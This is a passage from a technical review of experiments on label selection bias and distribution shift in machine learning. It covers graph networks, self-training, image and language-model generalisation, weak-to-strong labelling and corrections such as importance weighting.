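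A third option is to reverse the selection and favour papers whose neighbours share their label. If discordant papers are poor examples and nothing else matters, accuracy should be higher than with randomly chosen papers. Zhu and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, since they labelled only those neighbours that had the same class as the seed, yet accuracy fell. Having neighbours with the same label is therefore not enough to make a good training set, though it may still help, because the clustering might have cancelled out any benefit.

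Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence that some labelled nodes make worse training examples than others, in *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification*. They scored each labelled node by its "conflict", which measures how strongly labelled nodes of other classes influence its part of the graph. A high score suggests that a node lies near the boundary between classes. Across 50 randomly chosen training sets, some of which contained more boundary nodes by chance, GCN's performance had a correlation of −0.618 with total conflict.

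A random set with unusually many boundary nodes is also unrepresentative, so that correlation could still reflect shift. Chen and colleagues also gave the labelled nodes near class boundaries less weight in training, and GCN's score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points on all five networks they tested. Shift is a harder explanation to support here, because this weighting makes a random sample less representative of the graph. Boundary nodes do seem to be poorer examples, but the gains are small compared with a loss of 15 points, and we cannot tell from them how much of that loss is due to poorer examples.

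There is also evidence that a mismatch matters. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes work by Mao and co-workers on graphs whose links mostly join nodes of the same class and graphs whose links mostly join nodes of different classes. In each type of graph, the networks did well on nodes with the usual pattern of neighbours and struggled with the rest. They therefore had difficulty classifying discordant nodes where these were rare and did better where they were common, as would be expected if a mismatch were the cause. But the result concerns how well networks classify discordant nodes, not how much they learn from them. The comparison is also between different graphs, and in some of them a mixture of neighbours may itself help to identify a node's class.

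A mismatch of this type can arise without deliberate bias. *Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Squirrel, a common benchmark network in which training nodes have neighbours of their own class more often than test nodes do.

*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) proposes a split that supplies part of the missing control. The split ranks the nodes by a structural property, and the network trains on some of the nodes at one end. One test set contains unseen nodes from the same end, and the other contains nodes from the far end. The nodes in between are kept for validation. A low score on the first test set would show that the training examples are poor even without a shift. However, nodes at the far end may be harder for any network,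 so a full comparison would also need a network trained on randomly chosen nodes.

### Later experiments with graded shifts

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments*, varied the strength of a spurious correlation directly, without selecting which nodes got labels. They generated networks that change over time, where the chance of a link depends on two factors. One factor is always fully associated with a node's class. They set the other factor's association to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in the training data and to zero in the test data.

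DySAT, an ordinary network for changing graphs, had a test accuracy of 41.0%, 37.9% and 30.9% at the three levels of spurious correlation. Two other ordinary networks, GCRN (27.2%, 26.0% and 29.3%) and EvolveGCN (24.0%, 22.8% and 25.0%), did best where the correlation was strongest. Both did badly at every level and may not have learned enough from either factor for the correlation to matter much. No training set had a spurious correlation of zero, so the total loss in accuracy is unknown even for DySAT.

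The pattern is more consistent in a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which the networks predicted future collaborations between academics. The researchers added features built from a random sample of the links that would appear at the next time step, which revealed part of the answer. On average, the sample included 40%, 60% or 80% of those links in training but 10% in testing. The scores are the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a real link above a false one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

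| Model | Training and test AUC at 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DySAT | 84.7% and 70.2% | 89.8% and 64.0% | 94.0% and 62.2% |
| EvolveGCN | 78.8% and 69.0% | 79.5% and 62.7% | 81.1% and 60.1% |
| GCRN | 69.6% and 72.6% | 74.7% and 72.3% | 75.7% and 67.3% |

As the added features became more revealing, every model did better in training and worse in testing, probably because the models came to rely on those features. Poorer training examples would not explain this, because the original features and links were still there and the models fitted the training data more closely than before. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shortcuts do harm, but it doesn't show how often a biased choice of labels creates shortcuts this strong.

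In *SCL-GNN*, Zhang and Dai (2026) used a split closer to ordinary labelling practice, where the most important items tend to get labels first. In a network of 2.4 million products, they trained on some of the best-selling 20% and tested on others from that group, on the next 40% by sales and on the remaining 40%. The accuracy of all five GCN-based methods fell from each group to the next. It was 4 to 11 points lower on the middle group than on unseen best-sellers, and 8 to 13 points lower on the least popular products.

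Zhang and Dai found the same order when they split a network of papers by date. The five methods scored 3 to 14 points lower on papers from 2019–2020 than on papers from the training years. However, all five were designed to cope with shifts, and Zhang and Dai did not include a plain GCN, so an ordinary neural network's losses could be different.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang et al., 2026) compared twelve methods, including plain GCN and GAT. In one test, the methods were trained on nodes with many links and tested on nodes with few. Even GraphMAE, which had the smallest average drop over six data sets, lost 6.75 points. In another, they were trained on papers from 2010 or earlier and tested on papers from 2017 or later. OFA had the smallest drop there, at 9.6 points, so a method that is robust to one shift may not be robust to another.

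Guo and colleagues also measured how hard the under-represented nodes are to classify without the selection, which most of these studies leave out. In a separate fairness test, they used training sets that did not favour well-connected nodes, and compared accuracy on the fifth of test nodes with the most links and the fifth with the fewest. Most methods still did better on the well-connected nodes. For GFT, a pretrained graph model, the difference was 14.6 points on a network of Wikipedia articles and 3.6 on a network of photographic products.

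Some of the drop from well-connected to poorly connected nodes would therefore occur even if the training labels were a random sample. The two tests used different cutoffs between many and few links, so subtracting one result from the other would not reliably estimate the harm from selection.

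## Experiments on tables, images and text

Adding more labels chosen by the same biased rule helps show whether a model lacks information or is learning a wrong relation. Most of the graph experiments kept the number of labels fixed, but Zadrozny had already varied it in 2004 with census records.

### Census records

Zadrozny used the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. She made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. If 30% of the population were under 30, they would make up 79% of such a sample. She drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples at each of several sizes, up to about 20,000 records, and tested every model on the same unselected records. Age was one of the features, so selection depended on the features alone, with overlap.

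For logistic regression, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank as the samples grew. Its main problem had been too few older people in the training data, and larger samples included more of them. The soft-margin support vector machine also improved with more data, but its gap did not shrink, because its boundary depends on where the training cases are concentrated. Naive Bayes's error on the full population rose as the biased sample grew, because the extra records gave it more precise estimates of the wrong probabilities.

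The decision tree did surprisingly well, which contributed to the later dispute over local and global learners. Zadrozny suggested that this was because selection distorts which splits the tree uses but not the label frequencies among people in the same branch.

Collecting more records in the same way would therefore have been a good response to the bias with logistic regression but not with naive Bayes. However, the test covered only one data set, with selection on a single feature at one strength.

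### Samples drawn from one cluster

Real selection often acts on many features at once. In *DCAST*, Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024) compared three ways of imposing such bias on 11 data sets, including breast tumours, wines, spam messages and the Adult records. They trained logistic regressions, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and small neural networks on the selected examples, then tested them on unselected ones.

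Two of the methods do not use the labels. Joint bias favours examples close to the average of the whole data set, and Dirichlet bias assigns examples random, unequal chances of selection. Tepeli and Gonçalves developed the third method, hierarchy bias, which works separately within each class. It merges similar examples into clusters until one cluster has at least 30 members, then draws 27 examples from that cluster and three from the rest of the class.

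Hierarchy bias lowered accuracy the most on 10 of the 11 data sets. Its samples came from a few small regions and left others almost empty, while the samples from the other two methods were spread over the whole data set. A shortage of labels cannot explain the entire loss, because random samples with the same number of examples per class lowered accuracy less. The comparison with joint bias is less fair, because joint bias kept 63% of the available labelled examples on average and hierarchy bias 17%.

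The exception was a set of 1,797 handwritten digits, where joint bias did the most harm. Each digit had only about 43 labelled images, so a method that had to pick 30 of them could leave out only about 13.

Drawing 90% of the labels from one cluster is a stronger bias when the cluster is a small part of its class. In a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, each class had about 1,000 labelled examples. If the cluster contained 100 of them, its members were 81 times as likely to enter the sample as the other 900. In the earlier model with two equal groups, a 90% share made members of one group only nine times as likely to be sampled as members of the other. Tepeli and Gonçalves did not vary the 90% share, so their experiment shows which kind of bias is harmful but not how the harm grows as the share increases.

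### Models that label their own training data

A data set with few labels often comes with many unlabelled examples, and self-training is a common way to use them. A model trains on the labelled examples and predicts labels for the rest. Its most confident predictions are added to the training set as if they were true labels, and the process repeats.

Suppose a lender's selection of borrowers leaves it with outcomes for 100 people, nearly all salaried, and none for 1,000 self-employed applicants. A model trained on those outcomes makes confident predictions for 600 of the applicants and gets 240 wrong. If a second model is trained on the 100 real outcomes and the 600 predictions, about a third of its labels are wrong. Testing it on held-out borrowers would not reveal the errors, since those borrowers too are nearly all salaried.

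Self-training depends on confident predictions usually being right, and label selection bias makes them less reliable. Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024) found in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* that neural networks were overconfident even when the labelled examples were chosen at random, and more so when the selection was biased.

The experiments compared the two kinds of labelling on 13 data sets, with between 29 and 299 labels in each. Within each class, the biased rule favoured examples far from the class average, measured in the direction in which the class varied most. The chance of selection grew exponentially with that distance. At the setting used most often, each extra unit of distance multiplied the chance by about 7.4. The rule kept the class proportions unchanged, but selection still depended on both the features and the label.

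The table gives test accuracy on five of the data sets, averaged over nine runs. In the self-training columns, a prediction became a label if the network's confidence in it exceeded 80%.

| Data set | Random labels | Random labels, self-training | Biased labels | Biased labels, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 96.5% | 96.9% | 69.5% | 54.1% |
| Phishing websites | 88.5% | 89.4% | 67.4% | 65.3% |
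| Proteins | 73.7% | 75.5% | 57.6% | 56.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 74.0% | 75.4% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 81.4% | 84.3% | 75.7% | 80.9% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurred before self-training began. Biased label selection alone lowered accuracy on all 13 data sets, by an average of 14.2 percentage points (range 2.5 to 27.0). Self-training raised accuracy on every data set when the labelled examples were selected at random, but on only eight when the selection was biased.

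The mushroom data are the one clear case in which self-training made the harm from the bias much worse. Odonnat and colleagues also report an accuracy of 59.5% for the same combination, which would make the extra loss about 10 points instead of 15. On the other four data sets where self-training lowered accuracy, it did so by about two points or less, well within the variation between runs, so more often the unlabelled data just did not undo the harm.

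Results also depend on how a method picks its pseudo-labels, which are the predictions it treats as labels. On the mushroom data, a version that lowered its confidence threshold on a fixed schedule lost 6.5 points compared with no self-training. A version that set the threshold by weighing the estimated error of the new labels against their number gained 2.7 points. Under biased labelling, a lower fixed threshold usually worked better than a higher one, perhaps because the predictions with the highest confidence mostly concern examples like those already in the sample.

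Tepeli and Gonçalves found more widespread harm from ordinary self-training, which under hierarchy bias made their neural networks significantly less accurate on 10 of the 11 data sets. Random forests got worse on three data sets, while logistic regression improved on three and got worse on one. Selection bias may not be the only cause, since self-training also worked worst with neural networks when the labels were a random sample.

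Odonnat and colleagues varied the strength of the bias on the mushroom data by mixing the two labelling rules. Accuracy changed little until the biased rule accounted for 80% of the mixture, and then it dropped sharply. With 79 labels, an 80% mixture still contains about 16 random draws, while a 95% mixture contains about four. The calculation with two groups showed the same pattern, because losing the last few labels from a neglected group does far more harm than losing the first few.

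### Photographs with a dominant background

Image collections make it possible to vary selection in more steps. In *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, He, Shen and Cui (2019) built NICO for this purpose, a collection of nearly 25,000 photographs, each labelled with an object and a context, such as a dog on a beach or a boat on a river. They describe the problem as a difference between the training and test distributions, but they create that difference by choosing which labelled photographs enter the training set.

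In one experiment, a network learned to recognise nine kinds of vehicle. For each kind, the training pictures came from seven contexts and the test pictures from three others. One randomly chosen context supplied more training pictures than the rest, by a ratio that rose from 1:1 to 5:1.

| Dominant context against each other context | Its share of the training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
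| 1:1 | 14% | 37.1% |
| 2:1 | 25% | 35.2% |
| 3:1 | 33% | 34.5% |
| 4:1 | 40% | 34.1% |
| 5:1 | 45% | 33.7% |

Accuracy fell at every step, but more than half of the 3.3-point loss came at the first. Measuring the decline against the ratio exaggerates how much it slows, because each step adds less to the dominant context's share than the one before. Accuracy still fell most steeply over the first step when measured against the share. A second network, which included batch normalisation, lost 3.2 points and had its largest drop between 2:1 and 3:1, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

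Another experiment removed contexts altogether. The training pictures of each vehicle came from seven, six, five, four or three contexts, while the test pictures came from every context. Accuracy was 44.0%, 44.0%, 43.3%, 42.3% and 40.6%, respectively. Here the loss grew as more contexts were removed, as it did with the mushrooms.

The two curves bend in opposite directions, probably because the experiments cover different ranges of bias. Even at 5:1, each of the six minor contexts supplied 9% of the pictures, so no context nearly disappeared. The training set also never included the test contexts, so the network could benefit only indirectly from a better mix of the training contexts.

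Accuracy on the vehicle pictures was 63.0% with a random split and 37.1% in unseen contexts, but this 26-point gap overstates the effect of selection. The network trained on seven contexts scored only 44.0% when tested on all ten. If it got 37% right in the three unseen contexts, it got only about 47% right in the seven it had seen. Something besides the missing contexts, perhaps a smaller training set, must account for much of the gap.

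The graph experiments could not separate the effect of a mismatch between training and test data from the effect of poor training examples. He and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment that helps to separate the two. They kept the training ratio at 5:1 for ten kinds of animal and changed the test pictures. Accuracy was 37.2% when the dominant training context was rare in the test and 43.2% when it was common. Poor training examples cannot explain that difference, since the training set was equally biased throughout. The dominant contexts are also unlikely to have been easier on average, because He and colleagues chose them at random.

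More recent work suggests that the feature involved can matter more than the ratio. *SpurBreast* (2025) used breast MRI scans and selected training sets in which one irrelevant characteristic correlated with the label. When that characteristic was the scanner's magnetic field strength or the vertical alignment of the image, accuracy was close to 100% in training and validation but about 50% in testing. When it was the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%. The scanner's settings affect the appearance of the whole image, so they are probably easier shortcuts than facts about the patient. *SpurBreast* did not vary the correlation in steps, so its results do not give a curve to compare with NICO's.

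*SpurAudio* (2026) varied how misleading the background was in sound recordings. Its models had to recognise a class of sound from one or five labelled examples. In the ordinary test, the new recordings came from the same distribution as the labelled examples. In two harder tests, the backgrounds of the new recordings increasingly matched those of labelled examples from a different class. Accuracy fell at each step, with one example and with five. The tests covered only three levels, with no common scale, so they don't show whether the decline was speeding up or slowing down.

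### Language models trained on easy problems

Reliable labels for language models are most plentiful for problems that are easy to check, such as sums and school essays, but users also want answers to problems that few people can judge, such as open research questions. This selection often leaves no overlap between the labelled problems and the harder ones. Researchers usually study this as easy-to-hard generalisation rather than selection bias.

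Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises that work but reaches a less hopeful conclusion using a finer scale of difficulty.

They ranked the questions in six benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, by how thousands of existing language models had answered them. Their ranking uses a formula from educational testing:

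$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when θ equals β, and an 88% chance when θ is two units higher. The researchers estimated every β by fitting the formula to all the answers at once. They then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine.

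Fine-tuning helped most on groups closest in difficulty to the training group, and helped less as the difference grew. At large differences, some fine-tuned models did worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest group did well on other easy groups, but their performance dropped quickly on the harder half. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones.

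The pattern varied across datasets and model families. Training on one group of school science questions had almost no effect on performance on the others, however much the groups differed in difficulty. On school mathematics, Qwen models improved across much of the difficulty range, while Llama models mostly did not. Model size made little difference between 1 and 14 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far larger.

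Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. To measure how much selection hurt performance, they would also have needed a model fine-tuned on an equally large random mixture of difficulties. The groups were also small, with about 76 questions in the smallest benchmark and 1,200 in the largest. Some of the drops below the starting point could come from making five training passes over so few examples, though that would not explain why distance in difficulty mattered.

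Kordi and colleagues found that different questions are hard for people and for language models, which may be their most useful finding for the problem of label selection. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. School grade and expert ratings were also poor guides. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated generalisation because a set of problems that people consider easy contains many that are hard for models.

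That is a good criticism of those studies as tests of what a model can learn from problems it finds easy. But in practice people choose to label problems that people can check, and the older results are closer to practice in that respect. If human difficulty is nearly unrelated to model difficulty, a training set chosen this way covers most levels of difficulty for the model, and the selection may do less harm than the results for the ten groups suggest.

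The training method may also explain some of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) measured difficulty by task complexity, for example training on three-step plans and testing on five-step ones. Training on easy cases improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the given answers. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to other ways of training on the same labels.

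### Labels from a weaker model

When nobody can label the hard cases reliably, a developer may have to accept unreliable labels for them. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation imitate this with two models. A weak model, which stands in for the human supervisor, learns from true labels and then labels new data. A stronger model trains on those labels, and the hope is that it will end up more accurate than its supervisor. The usual score is the share of the gap between the two models that this training recovers:

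$$\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Most such experiments draw the weak model's training data and the new data from the same distribution. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They compare the situation to a radiologist interpreting scans from an unfamiliar machine. They describe the problem as distribution shift rather than selection bias, and the strong model has wrong labels rather than missing ones. But the labels are wrong partly because the weak model learned from an unrepresentative set of cases, much as in self-training.

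In the first experiment, the weak model was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the strong model was a more modern network. AlexNet was trained on ordinary photographs and then labelled distorted ones, with 19 types of distortion. The table covers some of these types. The strong model's accuracy with weak labels can be calculated from the other three figures.

| Distortion | Weak model | Strong model, weak labels | Strong model, true labels | Share of gap recovered |
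|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Brightness | 42.7% | 49.0% | 58.6% | 40% |
| Elastic stretching | 40.2% | 42.6% | 52.6% | 20% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 39.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Contrast | 9.2% | 10.3% | 52.0% | 3% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 8.9% | 30.9% | −9% |

The share recovered fell steeply while the weak model was still right about 40% of the time, and stayed near zero for the more severe distortions. The strong model was less accurate than its weak supervisor with six of the 19 distortions. That number rose to 11 when Jeon and colleagues included results from a second version, in which they had retrained AlexNet's final layer.

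The score can make a mild shift look worse than it is. With changed brightness, the strong model beat the weak one by 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.7 without distortion. The score still fell from 74% to 40%, because the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels had doubled. Comparing the strong model with the same model trained on true labels measures the harm more clearly. Weak labels lowered performance by 2 points without distortion, 10 with changed brightness and 42 with changed contrast.

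Natural shifts were nearly as damaging for images. Jeon and colleagues used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue samples from new hospitals and satellite pictures from later years. Models trained on the weak labels were on average only 1.1 points more accurate than the weak model, while training on true labels would have raised accuracy by about 38 points.

Distribution shift did less harm on text. In one task, rating product reviews, the weak models learned from one set of reviewers and then labelled reviews by others. A pair of Llama models recovered 11% of the gap with new reviewers and 31% with familiar ones, and a pair of Qwen models recovered 30% and 53%. In another task, predicting which answers people prefer, a weak model trained to judge helpfulness labelled answers for harmlessness. The strong model recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% when the weak model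 was trained to judge harmlessness.

These text results probably understate the harm. The strong models had more training examples in the shifted tests than in the unshifted ones, three times as many for preferences. The gaps for reviews were also small, at 1.6 to 4.4 points, so a half-point difference in accuracy can move the score by 10 points or more.

### Results side by side

Because the experiments measure bias on different scales, the last column of the table compares only the direction and shape of each decline.

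| Design | Bias strength | Loss of accuracy | Was the decline steady? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, young people favoured (Zadrozny) | 9 to 1 | Shrank with more data for logistic regression, persisted for the support vector machine, grew for naive Bayes | One strength only |
| One cluster favoured in each class (Tepeli and Gonçalves) | 90% of labels from the cluster | Largest of the methods compared on 10 of 11 data sets | One strength only |
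| Unusual examples favoured in each class (Odonnat and colleagues) | One setting for each of 13 data sets | 2.5 to 27.0 points before self-training | One strength only |
| Mushrooms, mixture of random and biased labelling (Odonnat and colleagues) | 0% to 100% biased | Small up to 80%, then large | No, sharp drop at the end |
| Vehicles, one context dominant (He and colleagues) | 1:1 to 5:1 | 3.3 points | Fell at every step, mostly at the first |
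| Vehicles, fewer contexts (He and colleagues) | Seven contexts down to three | 3.4 points | No, each later step cost more |
| Breast scans, label tied to field strength or alignment (*SpurBreast*) | One correlated training set for each characteristic | From near 100% in validation to about 50% in testing | One strength only |
| Sounds with misleading backgrounds (*SpurAudio*) | Three levels | Fell at both steps | Yes, but the levels have no common scale |
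| Language models, one level of difficulty (Kordi and colleagues) | One to nine levels away | From a gain to a loss against the model before fine-tuning | Broadly, but not on every benchmark |
| Distorted photographs with weak labels (Jeon and colleagues) | No distortion and 19 types | Share of gap recovered fell from 74% to −9% | No, steep at first and then flat |

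## What happens when the bias is corrected

The experiments so far do not settle why accuracy falls. The model may be too simple for the true relation, it may have learned a shortcut, or the labelled cases may be poor examples or unlike the rest. If a correction aimed at one of these causes restores accuracy, that explanation gains support. But a correction may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to selection, so it helps to try it on cases chosen at random for labelling too. A correction that fails does not rule out the explanation, because it may have left the cause in place.

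### Reweighting the examples

The oldest correction multiplies the loss on each training example by its importance weight. When selection depends only on the features, this weight is P(s=1)/P(s=1|x). Averaging the weighted loss ℓ over the training distribution gives

$$\sum_{x,y} \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}\;\ell(f(x),y)\;P(x,y)\,\frac{P(s=1 \mid x)}{P(s=1)} = \sum_{x,y} \ell(f(x),y)\,P(x,y)$$

The selection probabilities cancel and leave the model's error on the target distribution. The proof needs overlap, because cases with no chance of selection never contribute to the left-hand side. If selection also depends on the label, P(s=1|x,y) replaces P(s=1|x) in the second fraction, and the selection probabilities no longer cancel.

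For the straight line fitted to y = x², the 49/49/2 sample gives weights of 0.68, 0.68 and 16.7. Weighting produces the same line that equal shares would give and cuts the error on the target from 0.93 to 0.22. In the two-hospital example, weighting removes the model's reliance on the hospital and cuts the error from 0.38 to 0.22. Both weighting and adding the missing squared term remove the harm from selection, as expected if the harm requires both a biased sample and a model too simple for the true relation.

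### Why weights fade in large networks

A network that fits every training example has no errors to trade off against one another, so it is unclear what importance weights should change. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weight ratios they tried.

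In another experiment, which bears more directly on selection, they removed some of the photographs of one class and weighted the loss to compensate. The trained networks still favoured the class with more photographs, so the weighting did not undo a bias of known size.

The usual loss function explains much of this. Call an example's score m, where a higher m means that the model favours the correct label more strongly. For high scores, the loss shrinks like e^(−m), and a weight of w changes it to

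$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by 5.5, which matters a lot when scores are around 5 but very little when they are around 500. Once a network fits all its training data, it can keep reducing the loss by raising every score, so the weights matter less and less. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) showed formally that when a linear model can separate the classes, training converges on the widest-margin classifier whatever the weights are. As with the cow photographs, that classifier does not depend on how many examples lie at each point.

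Anything that stops the scores from growing should then preserve some of the correction's effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, did this, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training without limiting the size of the parameters, did not. They objected that the strength of the correction then depends on a regularisation setting with no clear connection to the size of the bias.

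Another option is to re-weight the loss and stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the network learns to separate the common classes about √R times sooner than the rare ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes. Weighting removes this delay, but the network eventually reaches the same solution with or without it. These results describe how fast a network fits its training data, so they better explain when weighting helps than how much it helps on new cases.

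Researchers can also change the loss function. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) used a loss that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m when the score m is high. Weighting an example by w then has the same effect as dividing its score by w, which matters as much at a score of 500 as at 5. They trained networks to fit every example in two datasets, one of cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one and the other a small, unbalanced sample of CelebA. With weighting applied to both losses, the new loss beat the usual one on both datasets, by as much as 9 percentage points.

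The best weights were larger than the importance weights. Wang and colleagues proved that, for linear models with far more features than examples, the error can approach zero if the weight is roughly the cube of the class ratio, or about 1,000 for a ratio of ten to one. In the same setting, the widest-margin classifier misclassifies at least one case in eight if the imbalance is severe enough.

Many practitioners now keep a large pretrained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there but have to be larger than usual. For two bell-shaped classes and a squared loss, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

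$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

where π₊ and π₋ are the training shares of the rare and common classes and δ is the number of parameters per training example. If the rare class makes up 20% of the sample and δ is close to zero, the weight is 4, the usual ratio of the two shares. If δ = 0.2, it is 7. At δ = 0.4 or more, no finite weight equalises the errors. On photographs of celebrities, too, the best weight rose as the number of training examples fell.

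Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting lost most of its benefit in large networks, but this does not rule out selection bias as the cause of poor generalisation, because the weights had little influence on what the networks learned. Discarding examples from the common class does change what a network learns. Byrd and Lipton found that it had an effect where weights did not, as did Sagawa and colleagues. However, discarding leaves less data to train on. In one of Stromberg and colleagues' settings, with δ = 0.2 and a rare class of 20%, their formulas give an error of 5.5% in each class with the best weight and 9.1% after discarding.

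### Making the learned features uncorrelated

Importance weights require some knowledge of the target. Fan and colleagues sought a correction for the agnostic setting, where nothing is known about the target. In their derivation, the problem came from correlations between stable features, which affect the label everywhere, and unstable ones, which do not. Since nobody knows which of a network's learned features are stable, they weighted the labelled papers to make all the features as uncorrelated as possible.

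If H_ij is the value of feature j for labelled paper i, the weights w_i minimise

$$\sum_{j \neq k}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i H_{ij}H_{ik} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i H_{ij}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i H_{ik}\Big)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted covariance of two features. Reweighting a few dozen labelled papers cannot remove every correlation, so the full method prioritises the features the network's last layer relies on most. Two further terms keep the average weight near 1 and prevent a few papers from dominating, which preserves the effective sample size. Training alternates between updating the network with the current weights and updating the weights with the current features.

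The table shows how many percentage points this added to the accuracy of GCN and GAT.

| Network and model | Random labels | ε = 0.7 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Cora, GAT | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.5 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| PubMed, GAT | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

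The gains were larger with biased labels than with random ones in every row, as expected if the method removes harm caused by selection. But only GCN on Citeseer gained more than three points, rising from 55.5% to 65.0% accuracy at ε = 0.9. In the same setting, GAT scored 64.8% without the correction and 66.3% with it.

Switching from GCN to GAT therefore helped about as much as changing GCN's weights. GAT may already have discounted many of the misleading neighbours that GCN has to average in. After correction, GCN was still 5.8 points less accurate than when it was trained with randomly selected labels and no correction, and the gap for GAT was 6.0 points. Both models may share a loss that decorrelation cannot repair. The selection rule could cause this loss by creating concept shift, or papers with mixed neighbourhoods could be less informative examples.

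The small gains with random labels have at least two possible causes. A random sample of 60 to 140 papers contains correlations by chance, and the method may remove some of them. Fan and colleagues also chose the best of 25 settings for their own method but used fixed settings for GCN and GAT, which could by itself produce a gain of half a point. On the NELL graph, where they reduced the number of labels without favouring any kind of node, the correction added 1.1 to 3.3 points to GCN's accuracy. This roughly matches or exceeds the gain on biased Cora, so some of the correction's benefit probably comes from steadier training on few labels.

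The method also doesn't fully match the theory behind it. In the hospital example, the harm came from the hospital's correlation with the square of the temperature, so decorrelating the hospital from the temperature itself would leave all the weights at 1 and the error at 0.38. Fan and colleagues note that squares and products of the features could be added, but each addition creates more pairs to decorrelate using the same few labels.

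Fan and colleagues confirmed that the weights reduced the total correlation between features on all three networks. They did not test whether accuracy rose most where the correlation fell most, which would be stronger evidence for their explanation.

Their comparison also includes GNM, which estimates each node's chance of selection and weights the nodes accordingly. At ε = 0.9, the version of GNM built on GCN scored below plain GCN on all three networks. It also scored below plain GCN when the labelled nodes were chosen at random, so the weights may not be the cause of its lower scores.

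### Matching labelled and unlabelled cases

Zhu and colleagues assume they know more about the target. They have the whole graph, including the features and links of the unlabelled nodes, and use it in two ways to make the labelled nodes resemble the rest.

The first is a penalty that the network pays during training:

$$\text{loss on the labelled nodes} + \lambda \cdot d(Z_{\text{labelled}}, Z_{\text{random}})$$

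Z stands for the network's internal features, and d is the central moment discrepancy, the same measure used for the size of a shift, with moments up to the fifth. The comparison group is a random sample of nodes, and computing the penalty does not require their labels. To keep the penalty low, the network must learn features whose distribution is similar in both groups.

The second is a set of weights that Zhu and colleagues compute before training by kernel mean matching. They describe each node by its connections to the rest of the graph, then choose weights that bring the weighted average of the labelled nodes close to the average of a random sample. The kernel measures similarity between pairs of nodes, which lets the comparison capture more than simple averages. Each weight is at least 0.2, and the total weight of each class stays the same.

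They applied both the penalty and the weights to APPNP, a graph network that first makes predictions from each paper's words and then spreads them along the citations. The spreading step has no learned parameters, so the penalty can't correct a bias that enters there, but the weights can. The results on PubMed with clustered labels were as follows.

| Model and correction | Accuracy on PubMed |
|---|---|
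| GCN, none | 60.6% |
| APPNP, none | 63.4% |
| APPNP, weights only | 66.4% |
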